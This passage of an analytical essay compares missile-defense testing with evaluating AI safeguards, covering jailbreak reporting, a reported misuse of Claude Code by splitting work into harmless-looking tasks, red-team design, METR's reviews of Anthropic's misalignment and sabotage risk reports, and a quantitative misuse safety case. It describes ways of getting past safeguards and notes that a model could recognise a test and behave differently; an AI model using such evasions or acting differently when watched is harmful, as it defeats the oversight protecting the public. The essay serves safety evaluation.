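Iran's attacks on Israel raise similar problems. Outside estimates put the share of ballistic missiles stopped in October 2024 at 60% to 80%. Israel tries not to fire interceptors at missiles heading for empty ground, so someone counting craters can't easily tell a failed interception from a missile the crews chose to ignore. During the June 2025 war, Israel's defense ministry claimed a success rate of 86%. The Wall Street Journal reported an analysis in which the share of missiles getting through rose from 8% in the first half of that war to 16%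 in the second. Iran may have learned which attacks worked, but Israel may also have started to ration its interceptors.

### What deployment shows about AI safeguards

AI developers learn about real attacks from users who post jailbreaks online, from researchers who report them privately or for a bounty, and from their own monitors. A reported jailbreak is better evidence than most of the evidence from the Gulf War, because the developer can run it again and see whether it still gets past the safeguards. Gulf War analysts had to infer missile defense failures from evidence such as craters.

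The number of reports is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength because it also depends on the prizes and on how many people try. Ten reports from 10,000 people who tried hard would be a better result than two from 100 people, but a developer usually doesn't know how many people tried unless they were part of an organized program.

Real attacks can also show how safeguards and the service around them fail together. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts and notified victims. The case shows that the safeguards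 could fail against a capable opponent, and that monitoring caught at least one such operation, though only after some of the break-ins.

A patch needs to be tested with a new adaptive attack, like any other change to a defense. If an attacker can get past it by rewording the reported jailbreak for five minutes, the patch has only delayed them by that long.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A developer that concludes no serious breach has happened because it has heard of none repeats the Army's mistake about craters. Someone who gets forbidden help has no reason to report it, and may keep the method secret so that it keeps working. Any harm may come months later, with nothing to connect it to the AI service.

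Suppose ten serious breaches happen in a month and the developer notices each with a probability of 5%. The chance that it notices none is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

If a developer has an 80% chance of noticing each of ten breaches in a month, it would miss all ten only about once in ten million months. So noticing no breaches can be good evidence that they are rare, but only if the developer knows how likely it is to notice one. It can estimate this by having a red team carry out breaches without warning the people who run the monitor. The estimate will be too high if real attackers hide better than the red team does, or if the developer tends to miss all the breaches for the same reason.

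Attackers may also be absent because they have gone elsewhere. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. An open model runs on the attacker's own computer, where no company can watch or ban anyone. Resold access is still subject to the company's filters but avoids its checks on who the customer is.

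A company's own figures can improve while this happens. Suppose a new filter cuts successful attacks through one service from 100 a month to 50, but attackers carry out 40 of the 50 blocked attacks with an open model instead. The company can truthfully report a 50% fall, although the public faces only ten fewer attacks a month.

The filter can still help. If the open model is less capable, some of the 40 attacks may fail or take longer, and the trade in resold access suggests that some attackers still think commercial models are worth paying for. The filter's value depends on how much more capable the protected model is than the best alternative, so it can fall without any change to the filter. The Centre also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. For these attacks,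 protecting the victims' systems may do more good than making one AI service harder to misuse.

### When speed of repair matters most

Defenders also adapt. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Patriot could not engage Iraq's faster Scuds, so the Army and its contractor changed the software in less than a week. They changed it twice more during the war, to intercept Scuds at higher altitude and to reduce false targets. In the long run, RUSI expects Russia's improvements to lead to changes in the Patriot, and those changes to lead to more by Russia.

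A repair has to arrive before the attack it is meant to stop. On February 25, 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that a software error made the tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so it looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing the loss of accuracy. It wrote a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

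How much speed matters depends on how long an attacker needs a hole to stay open. Let $F$ be the average time attackers take to find a new way through after the last repair, and $R$ the average time from then until the developer closes it. The safeguard is open for this share of the time:

$$\frac{R}{F+R}.$$

Compare two invented AI safeguards, one strong but slow to repair and the other weak but quick to repair:

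| | Strong, slow repair | Weak, quick repair |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a way through | 100 days | 10 days |
| Time to repair | 50 days | 1 day |
| Share of time open | 33% | 9% |
| New holes per year | 2.4 | 33 |

The weak safeguard is better against an attacker who needs two weeks of continuous help with a complicated project, because each hole closes after a day and the attacker has to keep finding new ones. But if an hour of access is enough to copy everything the attacker wants, the weak safeguard gives them 33 opportunities a year and the strong one gives them two or three. Quick repair would help even less against a nuclear attack that is over in half an hour.

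The repair time also includes the time it takes to notice the hole. If the developer of the weak safeguard takes 20 days to notice each hole and another day to fix it, the safeguard is open 68% of the time and loses its advantage. Developers who rely on quick repairs should report how long each hole stayed open after its first known use, as well as how soon they patched it after someone told them about it.

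Repairing safeguards quickly doesn't help once a developer has released a model for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but an attacker who has the old one can keep using it, so the safeguards have to be strong enough on the day of release.

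## Reaching a decision: independent testers and the safety case

Before a developer releases a model or a government fields an interceptor, someone has to decide whether the safeguard is good enough. That decision usually depends on a red team's results, but the team's failure to beat the safeguard means little unless the decision-maker knows who was on the team, what they knew about the safeguard and how much they wanted to succeed.

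### Who should play the opponent

| Tester | Skill | Access | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | Knows the design, but may share the designers' blind spots | Everything | Colleagues want to release the product | Whatever the employer approves |
| Paid outsiders | Depends on whom the developer hires | Depends on the contract | A fee, and perhaps another contract | Depends on the contract |
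| Bounty hunters | Ranges from novice to expert | Usually a customer's | Payment only for success | Depends on the program's rules |
| Government bodies | Specialists, sometimes with secret intelligence | Depends on law or agreement | Nothing to sell, but a policy to defend | Secrecy and agreements restrict it |

The developer's own team is the best choice for finding faults early because it can start at once and read every document. Its main weakness is that employees can profit from a launch. An employee with $1 million of company shares gains $50,000 if a launch raises the share price by 5%, more than the $35,000 top prize in Anthropic's bounty program. Even an honest employee may search less hard for a flaw that would delay the launch.

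Clymer and colleagues would therefore bar red-team members from owning shares in the developer. They would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for successful attempts, and drop anyone who does much worse than the rest. They would also stop the developer from training its safeguards on the red team's attempts, beyond the repairs it would make if a customer found a jailbreak. Otherwise the safeguards might become effective only against this team.

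Bounty hunters have no reason to go easy on the developer, but the pay may be too low to attract them. Anthropic's first bounty program paid about $20 per hour of estimated effort, and its public challenge paid about $15. Many experts could earn more elsewhere, and a criminal might pay more for a working jailbreak than the developer does.

A government body doesn't need the product to succeed, but it may need the company's cooperation. When the AI Security Institute published how long its red team took to break two systems, it didn't name them, so customers learned that safeguards differ enormously but not which company had the better ones.

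The Pentagon used deliberately unskilled opponents in its Countermeasures Hands-On Program (CHOP), in which small teams of young engineers built countermeasures to missile defenses with information and materials available to a less advanced country. A similar program for space systems, Space CHOP, began in 1999. Three or four times a year, it gave four young Air Force officers four months to find a weakness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The officers usually had a background in engineering or physical science but no experience with space systems, and they could use only open sources such as the internet and public libraries. Kleiman (2006) reported in *Group chops away at space system's weaknesses* that they succeeded more often than not.

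A success by such a team is more worrying than a success by experts, because an opponent with few resources could do the same. Its failure is only weak evidence that a state with a missile program would also fail. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, recommended testing missile defense against a much stronger opponent, using red teams from outside the program with full inside knowledge of the system. Outsiders have no design to defend, and the inside knowledge covers the possibility that an enemy has stolen the plans. But the team's members couldn't publish the details, so the public would have to trust their summary.

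The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judges tests that others run and does not play the opponent. It can read the secret data, report to Congress and refuse to approve a test plan, as it did with the Missile Defense Agency's master plan in December 2024. That refusal didn't take any interceptors out of service. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until the office has reported on its operational tests. But in 2002 the Pentagon exempted missile defense from many of its usual purchasing rules, and it fielded the interceptors first. The office is also part of the department whose weapons it judges, so a defense secretary can cut its staff.

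### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies have no equivalent of DOT&E, but some let outsiders review their risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers don't want. The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the third is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The sixth covers the case where the third is wrong, in which Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first and third claims.

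In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

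The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have reached the same overall rating but trusted the monitors too much. That mistake would become more serious as the models improved, because limited capability would no longer make up for weak monitoring.

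The models were improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. At this rate of improvement, a judgment that risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited needs an early expiry date.

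METR worked under different terms each time. In September, for a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had an unpaid agreement and fairly narrow access:

| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Mainly benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, plus ten business days with the model | Could edit it, subject to METR's approval |
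| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, and did neither |
| Research-speed assessment, November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In November METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a good reason for the redactions, but readers can't check the conclusions without the missing evidence. A company that shows its reviewers more will also want them to leave more out, so greater access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

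Anthropic announced the closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic kept no veto over the publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

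Before those terms took effect, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a building that also hosted some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to give up the audit. The October review is some evidence against the charge of closeness, since it sharply criticized Anthropic while the company still held a veto. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a risk is too high but can't stop a release.

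Reviewers can also end up relying on a lack of incidents, which is weak evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record makes open, frequent misbehavior unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against misbehavior that is rare or hidden.

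### Turning attack effort into risk

An auditor needs a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Misuse is easier to assess, because testers can pay people to act as misusers and time them. Clymer and colleagues use this kind of test in their example safety case, which argues that an AI assistant's safeguards keep the risk from novices below a stated limit.

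The developer first measures effort:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a misuser would need the assistant to answer.
2. Each red-team member tries to get them answered, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unprotected model gives.
3. The developer draws a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work.
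4. It adjusts the curves for safeguards that it tested separately, combines them and extends the result beyond the hours tested.

For account bans, the adjustment is the time it takes to replace each banned account. Repairs create a different problem, because a red-team member who finds a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered within a day, before the hypothetical developer's daily repair. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could use only about three answers a day, because practical work takes up the rest of the day. In their test, the developer therefore makes a repair after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

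The next step converts hours into risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage from a success, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance that someone who spends time $t$ succeeds. The yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

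Safeguards enter the calculation by making everything take longer. If an unprotected model lets a novice work through $Q$ requests per hour, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ hours. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another $E(r)$ hours, then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The misuser makes the same progress as with an unprotected model, but later, and some people give up before they get there.

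### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project takes a novice 300 hours without AI and 100 hours with an unprotected model. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 150 hours, so the project takes 250 hours with the protected model. Each year, 10 people would be willing to spend 300 hours on it, 14 would spend 250 (including those 10), and 40 would spend 105.

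| Situation | Hours needed | People who would spend that long | Attempts added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 10 | 0 |
| Protected model | 250 | 14 | 4 |
| Protected model, after someone shares a jailbreak that takes 5 hours to use | 105 | 40 | 30 |

If one attempt in 100 causes the harm, the protected model adds one disaster every 25 years, rising to one about every three years after the jailbreak spreads.

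In the example, the result depends most on how long it takes to evade the safeguards and how many people are willing to put in the hours. The unprotected model saves a misuser 200 hours. If evading the safeguards took longer than that, the misuser would do better to work without the model, and it would add no attempts. The difference between 150 and 200 hours is therefore important, although a developer might report either figure as "many hours of expert work". The number of willing people is harder to measure, because nobody can run a test to find out how many would spend 250 hours on a terrible crime. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of experts for this and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. If the experts' numbers are half what they should be, the two estimates of added attempts become 8 and 60.

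### The three policies

Since a shared jailbreak can undo the result, a test before release isn't enough. The hypothetical developer follows three policies:

1. It evaluates the assistant before release and doesn't deploy it if the estimated risk is above the limit.
2. It keeps a red team working for as long as the assistant is in service. The team can spend months on one idea, search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a misuser could.
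3. When an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, it strengthens the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which every safeguard suddenly fails. Novices were at different stages of their projects when the jailbreak appeared, and each then continued at the faster pace of someone with an unprotected model. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month deadline was short enough.

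The result depends on how quickly people can work. In the invented example, someone who started a 105-hour project on the day the jailbreak appeared and worked 40 hours a week would finish in less than three weeks, before a one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

### Which claims would an opponent break?

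The safety case arranges all this as a tree. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above the limit, and each claim below it supports the one above. These are the main supporting claims, with the ways they could fail:

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Expert judgment of capability tests | A misuser takes another route |
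| The test requests resemble real ones | Expert judgment | Misusers ask easier questions that add up to the same help |
| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison of the two | Misusers collect many answers before the daily repair |
| Red-team members are more capable than individual novices | Hiring, pay and access | A novice copies an expert |
| The assistant behaves the same in tests and in use | Arguments about the model's likely goals and abilities | It recognizes the test |
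| The time added for bans is not too high | A separate red team and expert judgment | Someone sells verified accounts cheaply |
| The risk would stay below the limit for a month if safeguards failed | Simulation | News of a jailbreak attracts more misusers |
| The developer will correct problems within a month | Written policies | It notices too late or has no repair |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies | Someone switches one off by mistake |

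The claim about the red team is the most vulnerable to an adaptive opponent. It compares individuals, and a contractor with a record of breaking safeguards is probably better at breaking them than a typical novice. But the novice doesn't need that skill if one person among millions of users finds a method and posts it. The second policy is meant to address this, but it works only if the red team finds the post about as soon as the misusers do.

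The claim that tested and deployed safeguards match is also fragile. The test allows three answers before a repair, while a real misuser with a new jailbreak has up to a day to ask every question. Clymer and colleagues could reply that novices don't know what to ask until they have tried the earlier steps. That is plausible for laboratory work, where each step can fail in its own way, but less convincing when someone can ask the assistant to list the questions and then answer them all.

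A misuser could also make only the requests that are easy to get past the safeguards, whereas the risk model assumes that people make the same requests as they would to an unprotected model. Suppose half of the 200 hours saved comes from requests that take only 20 hours to get past the safeguards. Someone who uses the assistant for those and does the rest unaided needs 300 − 100 + 20 = 220 hours, not 250. More than 14 people might be willing to spend that long, in which case the estimate of four added attempts would be too low. The developer can test for this by letting red-team members choose which requests to attempt and scoring them on the total time they save.

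The last claim in the table can turn out to be false even if no opponent attacks the safeguards. The evidence for it includes the argument that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it raised one of its past risk ratings as a result. A simple automated check, such as sending a forbidden test request through every route to the model each day, would be better evidence for this claim than a written commitment.

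### Deciding when the evidence is thin

A decision-maker will rarely have a safety case in which every claim is well supported. Suppose the developer in the example has set a limit of five added attempts per year. The estimate of four is within the limit, but only while no jailbreak spreads. If a shared jailbreak works for a share $x$ of the year, the expected number of added attempts is roughly

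$$4(1-x) + 30x = 4 + 26x,$$

which stays at or below five only if $x$ is no more than 1/26, or two weeks a year. The AI Security Institute's red team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the developer shouldn't assume that $x$ will be zero.

One response is to narrow the claim. The developer could say that the safeguards delay a novice who works alone and has no access to a shared jailbreak. This claim is accurate and easy to make, but it doesn't make anyone safer unless the decision changes too. The same is true of missile defense. A president who accepts DOT&E's narrow wording about the homeland system should plan for a crisis assuming that a warhead may get through. If the president instead believes the system works 97% of the time, he or she may take risks that the tests don't justify.

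Limiting access reduces the risk even if the safeguards are weak. If only one in ten would-be misusers could get an account under strict identity checks, a shared jailbreak would add about three attempts a year instead of 30, and the developer would stay within its limit even if the jailbreak worked all year. Testers can check the one-in-ten figure by paying people to apply for accounts they shouldn't get. Strict checks also exclude honest users, including students and small companies that can't pass them. The most determined misusers are the most likely to get around the checks. A developer can exclude fewer honest users by restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, such as detailed help with pathogens, to vetted laboratories.

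Releasing the model with a repair deadline makes sense if misuse takes a long time and the developer can detect it. The two weeks in the example are the total allowed for the whole year, including the time before anyone notices a jailbreak. If each jailbreak takes three days to notice and four to fix, two jailbreaks use up the full two weeks. The estimate is too pessimistic because people who are partway through misusing the model lose its help when the developer fixes the jailbreak, but it is too optimistic if misusers wait for a jailbreak and then all start at once.

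A deadline also needs a consequence for missing it, so the developer should decide before release who can restrict the model and what evidence would require them to do so. Otherwise, people will make that decision while weighing lost revenue against an uncertain estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest practicing the response beforehand. A drill would show whether a company that promises a repair within a week can meet that deadline.

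Refusing to release the model is the right choice when one failure would be catastrophic and the developer couldn't correct it in time. This is clearest when anyone can download the model or when someone could cause the harm with only a few hours of access.

The usual argument against refusing is that misusers will turn to another company's model, and the risk calculation can include this. If an open model already lets a novice finish the project in 240 hours, a protected model that takes 250 saves no time and adds no attempts. The argument is sound for a single release, but every developer can use it. If one company releases a model that cuts the time to 240 hours, the next can measure from 240 and release one that cuts it to 230, and each can report that it added very little risk. A regulator would do better to measure every model against the original 300 hours.

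Weak evidence that a defense works is a stronger reason to delay releasing an AI model than to delay fielding an interceptor. The model creates the danger its safeguards are meant to contain, so if they fail, the public is worse off than if the developer had waited. An enemy's missile exists whether or not the United States has interceptors, and even a poor interceptor might stop a warhead. The case for fielding it is weaker if leaders take more risks because they trust it, if the enemy responds by building more missiles, or if the money would have bought better protection elsewhere. A government that is unsure can keep the interceptors it has and refuse to pay for more until they have hit a warhead accompanied by decoys that an outside team designed.
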